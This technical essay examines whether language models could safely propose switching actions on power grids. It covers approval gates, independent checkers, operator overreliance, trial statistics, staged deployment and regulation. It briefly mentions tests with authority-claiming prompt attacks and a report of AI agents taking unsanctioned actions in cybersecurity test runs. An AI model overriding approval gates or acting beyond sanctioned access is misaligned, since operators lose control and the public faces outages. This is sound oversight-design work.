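One person writes the switching order, and at many utilities a second qualified person checks it against the network diagram, the tags and the clearances. The second person might notice that steps 2 and 4 are reversed, which would temporarily cut off bus 3. But nobody is likely to spot an overload by reading the order, so someone also has to run a power flow.

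The operator then moves the switches by remote control or reads the steps to a worker in the field. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) lists giving switching directions by telephone among an operator's tasks and notes that an operator can deal with only so many co-workers at once. NERC requires the person who receives a spoken instruction to repeat it, and the operator to confirm that the repetition was correct. This catches a misheard line number, but not an instruction that was wrong from the start. The worker reports back after each step and can see things that the control room can't, such as a switch blade that has not fully closed.

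Transmission operators in North America also need a certificate. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that they pass a NERC exam, train on their own network, get certified by fellow operators and decide by consensus. They must document and justify the actions they choose. The exam shows that an operator knows the rules, but it is weaker evidence that the operator can spot one bad proposal among many good ones.

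In an emergency, operators may shorten or skip these steps, as the dispatchers at Landesbergen did in 2006.

### eGridGPT

Choi and colleagues, mostly at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, designed eGridGPT, an assistant that simulates its suggestions before an operator sees them. The operator asks a question while live measurements, the state estimate and contingency results stream in. The language model drafts suggestions, and software simulates them on a digital twin and forwards only the most viable ones to the operator. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and the software simulates the options again. It removes any that could cause a major disruption, for example by disconnecting critical lines, and the operator chooses from the rest.

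This order of steps saves the operator from reading bad suggestions. However, the report does not list the limits a suggestion must meet to count as safe, so an operator could not tell whether "safe" includes N-1 security. According to the report, a person should stay in the loop because eGridGPT "is not legally accountable" and cannot carry out suggestions itself. That explains why a person has to take responsibility for the decision, but not how well that person would catch mistakes.

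The team tested only a supporting task, not switching suggestions. Utilities often use different names for the same equipment in their operating and planning models, and matching the names by hand takes weeks. Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced a list of matches within a minute, and a simulation based on the matched models closely followed one based on the state estimate. The team did not report how many matches were wrong.

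The laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has since put more emphasis on alarms. *AVEVA PI System + AI* (Choi, 2025) presented a proof of concept that connected eGridGPT to control room applications. In December 2025, *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presented SEA-IT, an alarm tool intended for floods of about 1,000 alarms an hour. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) showed SEA-IT's dashboard in June 2026, with a model running on local computers. The hurdles it lists include a lack of training data, because utilities' data are confidential, and extreme events that were not in the data used to train the AI. None of these presentations describes a control room that uses eGridGPT to choose switching actions.

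In one of Kroposki's slides, the alarm tool shows the operator the same "Y/N" prompt before rerunning a power flow, which is a harmless calculation, and before changing generators' output, which affects the grid. An operator who has answered "Y" to 20 calculations may answer the next prompt out of habit. It would be better for the tool to run harmless calculations automatically and request approval only for actions that have consequences.

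### An assistant that requires approval

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe a newer assistant for transmission control rooms. It works on a model of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 46 lines. The operator types a request, and a language model chooses from nine tools that retrieve measurements and notifications, show the network layout, run simulations and start forecasts. A program between the model and the tools enforces four rules:

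- Only the listed tools can run.
- A request can take at most five steps.
- Tools with side effects need the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results comes from a tool.

To follow the last rule, the model refers to each result by a label such as F1, and the program fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the program withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the tool's results instead.

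When the model proposes using a tool with side effects, the program pauses and issues a single-use code. The code works only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments, so approval to simulate the loss of one line doesn't cover simulating the loss of another. The operator must approve through a separate prompt, not by typing "go ahead" in the chat. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists role-based access among the requirements for such assistants. Role-based access would let a utility restrict approval to certified operators.

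The code expires after five minutes by default, which may be too long for switching because the code stays valid even if the state of the network changes. With that limit, an operator on 4 November 2006 could still have approved a 22:06 proposal at 22:10:30, two seconds after the European grid had split into three. A gate for switching would have to repeat its checks when the operator approves the action.

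So far, the approval rule covers only three tools. Two start forecasts, the third simulates the loss of lines, and none of them moves a switch.

Mylonas and colleagues compare their assistant with seven earlier systems, including eGridGPT. They credit none of the seven with rules that block a model's actions while it runs. Only eGridGPT gets partial credit for human approval, because its operators review suggestions but no mechanism makes the review mandatory. The comparison relies on published descriptions, which Mylonas and colleagues note may leave out some features. They also chose the five criteria, and only their own system meets them all.

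### What the tests measured

The team ran 118 tasks five times each with Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. All four rules held in all 590 runs, and again in 1,416 runs with four models. These runs included attacks that claimed special authority or tried to reuse an old approval code. Mistral-Nemo chose the right tool in 96.5% of the runs that tested this and completed 93.7% of all tasks. When the team removed the program that enforces the rules, nothing was left to ask for approval, and the model used tools without it in all 45 runs that required approval.

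The tests show that the program waits for approval, but not that a person would approve the right proposals, because the test software approved them automatically in place of an operator. In three of 60 ordinary approval tasks, the model proposed simulating the loss of only one line when the request named two. All four rules still held in these runs because they don't require the proposal to match the request. An attentive operator might have noticed the omission.

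In another 11 of 310 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or arguments. It sometimes retrieved the generation forecast instead of the load forecast, or ran the power flow for the neighbouring hour. Every number in these answers came from a tool, and the display showed its source and time, so an operator could have caught the mistake by reading the labels.

A number from a tool can also misrepresent the grid. The simulation divides the measured total load equally among the model's 20 loads. If the total is 6,000 MW, each gets 300 MW, regardless of where people are using the power. An overload caused by high demand in one city might therefore not appear in the results, even though the label correctly names the simulation as the source.

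Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators working with and without the assistant and to measure how often they catch answers from the wrong source.

### How well operators catch bad advice

There is very little evidence from grid operators on this question. Viebahn and colleagues studied GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch operator TenneT that suggests ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. All eight senior operators who used it took part. They worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding an overload and looking up a remedy. Four needed no help, the other four asked for some, and nobody failed. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100.

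These scores show that operators can use the tool, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong, because, as the team acknowledges, the test contained no poor suggestions. The test also put the operators under little pressure, and the three who rated their workload gave it the lowest possible score.

The last step in using GridOptions is to open a drawing of the substation that shows exactly which switches to move. The three operators whom the team recorded sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the switching actions. This is sensible when the tool proposes a familiar action correctly, but the drawing is where they would notice that the tool had picked the wrong breaker.

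GridOptions shows several plans, with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that people are less likely to trust a tool too much or too little when it does this than when it gives a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is plausible, since comparing plans makes an operator think about their differences. But the TenneT study did not compare the two designs, and offering several plans does not help if the same wrong line rating affects them all.

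In an earlier American trial, the only participant often disregarded a tool's advice rather than trusting it unduly. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested a neural network that recommended fixes for contingency violations. The participant, a research engineer with control room experience, solved scenarios with and without the tool in trials of about ten minutes and did about equally well either way. The tool's advice often differed from normal practice, and it identified equipment by bus numbers, while operators know substations by name.

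The trial did not measure how often the operator accepted bad advice. Disregarding advice does not show that an operator can catch errors, since one who refuses every proposal also rejects all the good ones.

The European project AI4REALNET, whose partners include TenneT and the French operator RTE, is preparing broader tests for electricity, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring trust and workload. It gives no figures for how often operators catch errors.

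Researchers in other fields measure overreliance on AI by planting bad advice. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents software for such experiments, defines overreliance as a tendency to agree with an AI even when it is wrong. In an experiment on choosing targets in physical space (*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, 2025), a simulated AI gave the best answer in five of eight trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one. Participants knew that suggestions could be wrong, but not how often, and got no feedback after each trial. A utility could similarly plant infeasible switching actions in a training simulator.

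A test with only a few planted errors cannot rule out a high miss rate. Suppose that each of TenneT's eight operators reviewed one infeasible plan and all eight rejected it. The true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate eight reviews would produce no misses about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 20% takes at least 14 reviews without a miss, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59. Repeated reviews by the same few operators provide weaker evidence, because their mistakes are related.

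### How the misses combine

Suppose that 5% of proposals are infeasible, the checker misses 5% of those, and operators miss 20% of the infeasible proposals that reach them. Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are infeasible. The checker rejects 475 of these and passes 25. Operators then refuse 20 and approve five, or one in every 2,000 proposals.

This calculation assumes that the operator is as good at catching the checker's misses as at catching any other infeasible action. If the operator sees only the checker's data and misses the same cases, as in the shared-evidence failures that Xia describes, all 25 get through, or one in 400.

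Most control rooms are probably somewhere in between. If s is the share of the checker's misses that the operator has no means of detecting, the share of proposals that are infeasible and get through is

0.05 × 0.05 × [s + 0.2(1 − s)]

With s = 0.5, this is 0.0015, or about one in 667. Reducing s to zero would lower the number by two thirds, while cutting the operator's miss rate in the detectable cases from 20% to 10% would lower it by only about 8%. In this example, giving the operator independent information reduces the number much more than asking for closer attention to the same screen.

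A good checker also makes the operator's task harder, because infeasible proposals become rare. If it passes all 9,500 feasible proposals and 25 infeasible ones, only one in 381 of the proposals the operator sees is infeasible. At 100 proposals a day, an infeasible one would reach the operator about every four days. After several days of approving feasible proposals, an operator may well miss more than 20% of the infeasible ones. An experiment in which three of eight suggestions are flawed can't measure this effect, so a utility would also have to plant occasional errors over weeks of simulator work.

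Operators also refuse good actions. If they wrongly refuse 2% of the feasible proposals, they block 190 good ones while stopping 20 bad ones. This may be acceptable if a bad action can black out a city. It is harder to justify during restoration after a storm, when each refusal leaves customers without power for longer.

### What the operator needs to see

Operators need to understand "the assumptions and computational path" behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026). For a switching action, a short table can hold most of this. Suppose that a model proposes opening one of the town's three 100 MW lines early in the morning, when demand is 95 MW. The screen might show:

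| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Action | Open line 2 from the power station to the town until 12:00, for maintenance |
| Limits checked | Line ratings, now and after the loss of any one line (DC power flow) |
| Limits not checked | Voltage, stability, relay settings, crew clearances |
| Smallest margin | 5 MW, on the last line if another is lost |
| Age of data | Town's demand measured 20 minutes ago |
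| If nobody acts | Network stays N-1 secure; maintenance waits |

The action passes every check, so a green tick would be correct, but the table shows why an operator might still refuse it. If demand is rising by 1 MW every four minutes, it has used up the 5 MW margin in the 20 minutes since the last measurement, and it will keep rising through the morning. The operator can see this problem only because the table lists the margin and the age of the data together.

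The row on unchecked limits shows the operator that somebody still has to check the voltage and find out where the crew is. Without it, an operator may assume that "feasible" means everything has been checked.

The last row is easy to leave out because the proposer is meant to suggest actions. In this example, doing nothing causes only a delay. If the lines were already overloaded, the row would show how long they could safely stay that way, and refusing would be a much more serious decision. In the TenneT study, operators looked at the default plan and its overloads before they looked at the alternatives.

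An operator who has to translate bus numbers into substation names has less time to decide and another chance to make a mistake.

It is less clear whether the screen should show the language model's own confidence. In Harvard SEAS's *Bringing GPT to the grid*, the engineer Na Li says that models should be able to answer "I don't know" or report only 50% certainty. This could help an operator decide which proposals to question. But a confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, and it can't replace the 5 MW margin, which comes from a calculation. The model's explanation has the same limits. GridDebugAgent, for example, repaired its network correctly but probably named the wrong cause.

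### Whether minutes are enough

The main objection to human approval in near-real-time use is that a few minutes are too short for the operator to repeat the analysis, so approval becomes a click that adds delay and makes everyone feel safer than they are. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE described operators as facing more information, more applications and more coordination in real time. In the trial by Wenskovitch and colleagues, the participant dealt with one problem at a time, but his heart rate still suggested that his mental load rose between the third and fifth minutes and stayed high while he explained the steps to others.

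The objection is strong for actions needed within seconds, but much switching allows more time. GridOptions plans up to a day ahead. In 2006, E.ON Netz had more than 33 hours between the shipyard's request for an earlier time and the opening of the Conneforde-Diele line, plenty of time to run an N-1 calculation and call its neighbours.

Operators can also do some of the review in advance by studying responses to likely faults and approving each for stated conditions. When a fault occurs, the gate repeats the calculations on the current network, and the operator only has to confirm that the situation is the one they planned for. This doesn't help with a fault that nobody foresaw.

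Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, move human review even earlier, to the training stage. They trained a program to set generators' output and voltages on simulated 30- and 118-bus networks, with no switching. A language model scored the program's decisions during training, and experts could correct the scores. Training with the corrected scores gave better results than using the language model's scores alone, and the finished program acts without waiting for approval. But this review doesn't replace a veto, because the experts only influence how the program behaves in general and can't stop a particular bad action.

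If the gate does the calculations, the operator can use even a short review to consider facts that the network model often lacks. The operator may know that a crew has just radioed from the line, that a switch position is unconfirmed, or that a neighbouring system operator has called about a lower limit, as RWE TSO did in 2006. Weighing these facts takes an operator much less time than calculating a power flow by hand.

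The number of proposals must not exceed what the operator has time to review. If a proper review takes three minutes, one operator can handle 20 an hour. If the model sends 30 in an hour, the operator has to cut each review to two minutes or leave ten unanswered. The software therefore needs a limit on how many proposals it sends and a rule for handling unanswered ones.

In the system by Mylonas and colleagues, a proposal expires if the operator doesn't respond. A system could instead carry out the action unless someone objects within, say, two minutes. This is faster, but the action may go ahead unchecked when the operator is busiest. Letting proposals expire is the safer default for maintenance and for saving energy. Where inaction is dangerous, a verified fallback should act instead. Protective relays already trip lines without approval, because a short circuit has to be cleared in a fraction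 of a second.

A veto is therefore worth keeping where the operator has enough time and some information that the checker lacks. Where either is missing, a utility should not count on the operator to catch what the checker misses. In the example above, it should plan for one infeasible action in 400 proposals rather than one in 2,000.

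## What near-real-time deployment would have to demonstrate

In near-real-time use, the operator's review of a proposal and all the other steps have to fit into one operating cycle, so the operator has only the time the other steps leave. It is reasonable to assume a five-minute cycle, since MISO already aimed to compute a state estimate every five minutes in 2003. A utility that wants a language model to propose switching actions would have to show that the whole process works within the cycle on its own network, during storms as well as on quiet nights.

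### A five-minute cycle

Suppose the model proposes opening one of the town's three 100 MW lines for maintenance while demand is 95 MW, and the breakers work by remote control. The cycle might run like this:

| Step | Time allowed | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Collect measurements | 10 s | 0:10 |
| Compute the state estimate | 30 s | 0:40 |
| Language model proposes an action | 20 s | 1:00 |
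| AC power flow and N-1 check | 60 s | 2:00 |
| Operator reviews | 120 s | 4:00 |
| Repeat the critical checks on the newest estimate | 20 s | 4:20 |
| Send the command and move the breaker | 10 s | 4:30 |
| Confirm the result from new measurements | 20 s | 4:50 |

These times are assumptions. LARA, Grid-Agent and TwinGridShield used small test networks and did not time the whole chain on a full-size grid. The 20 seconds for the proposal is close to LARA's median on 33 buses, but a real network would need a much longer description. On 14 August 2003, MISO completed its contingency analysis seven minutes after a good state estimate. That is longer than this entire cycle, although an analyst had to guide the software by hand and computers are much faster now. Huang and colleagues' 50-second search on 2,000 buses is more encouraging, but it left out N-1 security.

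TwinGridShield's 0.18 milliseconds should not be used to fill the gap, because it is the time for one DC check on 14 buses. If the time for a power flow grows in proportion to the number of buses, each calculation on a grid with 10,000 buses would take about 0.13 seconds. With 15,000 lines and transformers, an N-1 check needs 15,001 calculations, which would take 32 minutes on one processor or about 19 seconds on a hundred. The true figure could be lower, because part of the 0.18 milliseconds may be a fixed overhead, or higher, because AC calculations take longer than DC ones. Only a timing test on the utility's own network model can determine it.

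The schedule has ten seconds to spare. If the checks reject an action, a second attempt takes 20 seconds for the model and 60 for the checks, which leaves the operator 50 seconds instead of 120. The model could propose several actions at once and the checker could test them in parallel, but then the operator might have more to read. Some checks don't fit the schedule at all. The smart-meter readings in Xia's experiments take minutes to arrive on request, so a utility would need sensors that report continuously.

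*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, also lists latency among the problems of adding AI to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It gives no figures because timing requirements differ so much between sectors.

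### When the network changes or a step fails

At 2:00 on the clock, the proposal passes. With one line open, the other two would carry 47.5 MW each, and if one of them failed, the other would carry 95 MW, within its 100 MW limit. At 3:10, while the operator is reading, a fault trips one of the two lines that were supposed to stay in service. If the operator approves the proposal, a single line will supply the whole town. That line can carry the load, so the proposal would still pass a check of present flows, but a fault on that line would black out the town.

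The repeated check at 4:00 catches this because it uses an estimate that the software computed during the review. To finish in 20 seconds, it recalculates only the contingencies that came closest to a limit the first time. This shortcut is reasonable if demand has only drifted, but if a switch has moved, a different contingency may now be the dangerous one. Any change in the layout should therefore send the proposal back for a full check in the next cycle. The gate should also cancel the command if a breaker trips during the last few seconds, although a gap of a second or so will remain that no software can close completely.

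A fresh check still covers only the present. Maintenance may keep a line open for eight hours, and the flows can change greatly in that time. In 2006, a schedule change raised the flows only about 20 minutes after the switching. The gate therefore has to test a lasting action against the forecast for each hour as well as the current estimate, and forecasts are less accurate than that estimate.

A breaker may open even if the signal that reports its position is lost, so a missing confirmation doesn't mean that the command failed. But the software shouldn't treat the command as successful either. In the five-bus ring, the order was to close 3–4 and then open 2–3. If 3–4 hasn't closed, opening 2–3 cuts off bus 3. The sequence has to stop until a measurement or a person confirms the breaker's position.

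The measurements can also test the network model. After the line opens, the flow on each of the town's remaining lines should rise from about 31.7 to 47.5 MW. If the flow on one rises to 60 MW instead, the lines are not as similar as recorded, and the utility should correct the records before the gate approves any other switching nearby.

If the checker itself is down, the gate should release nothing from the language model, and operators should go back to their ordinary procedures. An availability of 99.9% still allows almost nine hours a year without a checker, or about 105 five-minute cycles. Those hours are likely to cluster during storms and major disturbances, when unrecorded line outages like those that stopped MISO's state estimator in 2003 are most common. A utility should therefore report availability separately for its worst days.

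A checker can also stop working without anyone noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did. One remedy is to test it every minute with a proposal it should reject, sent on a path that leads to no real equipment, and to sound an alarm if the rejection doesn't arrive. A similar test of the alarms in Ohio could have revealed the stall within minutes.

If time runs out, a maintenance proposal can expire, but an overload needs the prepared fallback, which has to start early enough to work. If disconnecting load takes 40 seconds and the line can tolerate the overload for four minutes, the software has to stop waiting for the language model within 3 minutes and 20 seconds of the overload starting, even if a better plan might be seconds away.

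### The evidence

A demonstration on a few test cases would leave most of this open. A utility, or a regulator reviewing one, could ask for the following:

| Subject | What the utility should show |
|---|---|
| Limits | A list of the limits that the gate checks and those it doesn't, with a rejected test case for each one it checks |
| Data | The age and typical error of every input when the command goes out, and what the gate does if one is missing |
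| Independence | Measurements, code and access rights that the proposer doesn't share or control |
| Availability | The share of cycles in which every check finished on time, including storms |
| Fallback | Drills in which staff switched off the model or the checker without warning |
| Logs | Past decisions that somebody else has reconstructed from the records alone |
| Changes | A list of the changes that trigger new tests, and the results of those tests |

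It helps to set numerical targets before testing starts. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, CISA sets targets of 30 days' warning and 25% less downtime. For switching, a utility might require that fewer than one in 10,000 actions that pass the gate be infeasible, that the gate reject no more than 5% of feasible actions, and that checks finish within a minute in 99.9% of cycles. The limit on rejections is needed because a gate that rejected every action would meet the first target.

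The checker's code, as well as its measurements, would have to be independent of the language model that proposes the actions. If the same model wrote the code and used the limit from the wrong end of a line, the mistake could appear in both the proposal and the check, and a test written by that model might miss it too. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the checker and its tests written separately and by testing it on past incidents with known outcomes, such as the opening of the Conneforde-Diele line with the 2,100 A limit.

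Logs seem to be a weak point today. One expert in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) estimates that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why. For a switching action, the log needs to include the state estimate, the version of the network model, the limits, the prompt, the model's full answer, every check result, the operator's decision and the final measurements. The answer has to be saved along with the prompt because language models usually include some randomness, as CISA notes, and may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The checker is deterministic, so anyone with a good log can rerun it and should get the same result. CISA also recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise an investigator might not be able to tell whether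 the operator or the model sent a command.

Retesting may be the hardest requirement to keep up. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) describes how a vendor's update to a language model can change the recommendations an operator sees without changing anything in the configuration that the utility monitors. NERC's standard CIP-010 has utilities compare changes with a recorded baseline, but this works only if somebody notices the change. A vendor might also turn on a feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee might connect an approved tool to new data. Ampyx Cyber is a security consultancy that sells advice on managing such changes, but the problem is real. A contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice before an update would remove part of the problem, as would running the model on the utility's own computers.

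The tests needed after a change depend on what changed. A new model or prompt may affect the number and kind of infeasible proposals that reach the checker. In the example with operators, 5% of proposals were infeasible and the checker missed 5% of those. If 10% of a new model's proposals are infeasible, twice as many infeasible actions get past the same checker. Even more could get past if the new model's mistakes involve limits that the checker leaves out. A new line or transformer requires tests of the checker and its network model, even if the language model stays the same.

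### How many trials are enough

The calculation for TenneT's eight operators works for any number of trials. After n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives

p ≈ 3/n

Rafy's 500 trials would therefore be compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, even if the safety labels had been independent of the gate. At that rate, a system that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, could make between one and two unsafe switching actions a day.

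To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the utility needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 104 days at the same pace. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 trials, or 165 days. A system with a true rate of one in 10,000 would still carry out an unsafe action about every five weeks. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take more than 28 years.

The 104-day estimate is optimistic for two reasons. First, most five-minute cycles need no switching, so a utility that makes ten switching decisions a day would need more than eight years to collect 30,000 of them. Second, successive trials are rarely independent. At 14:00 and 14:05, the network has almost the same flows and the model receives almost the same prompt, so a second success adds little evidence. If the 12 proposals made in an hour count as only about one independent trial, the 104 days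 would become nearly three and a half years.

The failure rate may also vary with conditions. Suppose that storms account for 1% of the 30,000 trials. The utility then has 300 storm trials without a failure, which is still compatible with a failure rate of 1% during storms. So the overall rate can be below one in 10,000 even if the system fails once in every hundred actions during storms, when people most depend on it. The utility should count trials during storms, maintenance outages and unusual layouts separately, and it can't claim anything about conditions that never occurred during the trials.

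A utility can save a lot of time by testing the gate directly. If 5% of the model's proposals are infeasible, 30,000 proposals contain about 1,500 infeasible ones, and the other 28,500 say nothing about whether the gate misses bad actions. Engineers could instead give the gate 1,500 infeasible actions in a simulator. If it rejects all of them, its miss rate is below 0.2%, and

0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001

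which is the same one in 10,000. This calculation takes the 5% as known, and it holds only if the test actions resemble the ones that the model proposes. An engineer who plants 1,500 obvious overloads learns little about proposals that fail by a narrow margin or because of an old record. The best source of test actions is therefore a collection of the model's own rejected proposals, together with cases in which engineers have deliberately corrupted the gate's data.

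Simulated trials are also much faster. If each takes ten seconds, 100 computers can run three million in under four days, enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million on the simulated network. The real network will differ from it in ways nobody has thought to simulate, and more trials don't reduce the risk from those differences. At some point, a day spent checking phase labels and relay settings in the field reduces risk more than another million runs.

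### Shadow operation, advice and limited automatic action

A utility can move from a simulator to full control in stages. CISA recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing, then moving to realistic out-of-service systems with real hardware connected, and only then to production. For switching, the first stage on a live network would be shadow operation, in which the model receives live data and the software records its proposals without carrying them out.

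Access rights have to enforce the separation between the model and the control network. According to Ampyx Cyber, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI system no standing connection back in. This restriction does not interfere with shadow operation, because the model does not need to send commands.

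Shadow operation gives realistic data at little risk. It shows how often the estimate arrives late, how long the checks take and how many proposals fail them. But because nobody carries out the proposals, engineers can't observe their effects. To label the proposals as feasible or infeasible, they need a more accurate calculation than the gate's, made afterwards with corrected measurements, AC equations and simulations over time. If an operator happened to choose the same action, engineers can compare the predicted flows with the measured ones.

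Sequences of actions are a bigger difficulty. If the model would have closed a tie switch at 10:00 and the operator didn't, the network at 10:05 reflects the operator's decision, so the model's second action can't be tested under the conditions its first would have created. Shadow operation can therefore validate single actions, but longer plans still depend on simulation.

In the second stage, operators see the proposals as advice, and tests with planted errors become important. Operators' decisions no longer provide a clean comparison, because the advice may influence them. Showing the advice only on randomly chosen shifts would preserve a baseline. The utility could then compare outage duration, the number of overloads and how often operators had to correct an action on shifts with and without advice, instead of only counting approvals.

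Automatic action should begin with a narrow class of moves. For example, the utility might let the software use remotely controlled switches to move the open point between two lightly loaded feeders when no crew holds a clearance on either. It could permit one such move an hour, require a margin on every limit, and suspend automatic switching whenever the measured flows differ from the prediction. Each condition makes the system less useful but reduces the range of situations the trials have to represent. After an unexplained discrepancy or a change of model, the system should return to advice or shadow operation until it passes the tests again.

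The stages also need to compare the language model with ordinary software. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established capability already meets the need before they turn to AI. Conventional programs can already isolate faults and close tie switches automatically, and simpler methods did about as well as the language model in the cases studied by Christou and colleagues and by Chehade and Zhu. If the utility runs the language model and a conventional program side by side in shadow operation, behind the same gate, it can find out whether the language model finds better actions often enough to justify the extra testing.

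### Guidance and law

CISA and its partners, from the United States and six other countries, published voluntary guidance in December 2025. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise limiting AI's active control when no person is in the loop and setting thresholds at which the system returns to non-AI methods.

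The agencies define safety as protection from physical harm to people or property, which leaves some doubt about which switching actions involve it. Closing a switch onto a line where a crew is working clearly does, while moving an open point to save energy seems not to unless the new layout overloads a cable. A language model appears to follow the agencies' advice if it only proposes actions and the gate and the operator can each reject them. It would be making safety decisions, however, if it could choose which limits to check or declare a clearance closed. The agencies do not object to recommendations as such, since they mention systems that give them to operators as a possible use of AI.

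The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which brings binding duties on risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then fall under the duties only if their developers substantially modify them later, and systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A utility that installs a language model in 2027 would therefore want to know whether replacing it with the next version counts as a substantial modification.

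McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, an infrastructure system is high-risk if it meets three conditions. The developer must intend it as a safety component, it must be used to manage infrastructure such as the supply of electricity, gas or water, and the authorities must have designated the company using it as a critical entity. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, so software that only improves performance or reduces cost doesn't qualify.

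It is unclear whether a switching assistant would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. The Commission does not classify as high-risk a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads in time, because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. An assistant that suggests how to reduce losses resembles the outage-warning system. One that relieves overloads automatically is closer to the anomaly detector, and Orrick notes that a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

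An operator's approval doesn't settle whether the system is high-risk either. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status under the draft guidelines, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The gate protects the network more directly than the language model does, but it may not be an AI system under the Act if people wrote all its rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

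In North America, the mandatory rules apply to the operator whatever software it uses, so a transmission operator has to complete its real-time assessments on time whether a person or a language model proposed the last switching action. According to a blog post on Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity standards are mostly older than generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that the rules NERC proposed in November 2026 deal with the reliability risks of large computing loads, meaning data centres as customers of the grid, rather than with AI as a tool for operating it.

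*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to describe every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common frameworks for managing AI. The commission's definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations, so utilities would have to list a switching assistant even if it never sends a command. The commission named hallucinations, configuration errors and cyberattacks among the risks. Regulators can use the resulting inventory to find such systems, but they would need test results of the kind described above to know whether one is safe.

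### What utilities run live

The AI uses that New York's utilities have described so far do not include operating breakers. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, Consolidated Edison uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and detecting early signs of equipment trouble. National Grid uses a system to find spare capacity for connecting large customers, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage trees near its lines. In October 2026, Wilden found a similar pattern more widely, with utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and uneven or unauditable results holding back broader use.

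ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a way to give operators real-time insights and recommendations so they can decide faster at critical moments. However, machine learning covers much more than language models, and forecasting wind power is a different kind of help from proposing to open a line.

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme for applying AI to science and energy, funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Such a programme could produce the first published trial on a full-size network that gives the time for every step, the limits checked and the number of infeasible actions that got through.

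None of these accounts, as of late 2026, describes a utility that lets a language model choose switching actions on a live network.
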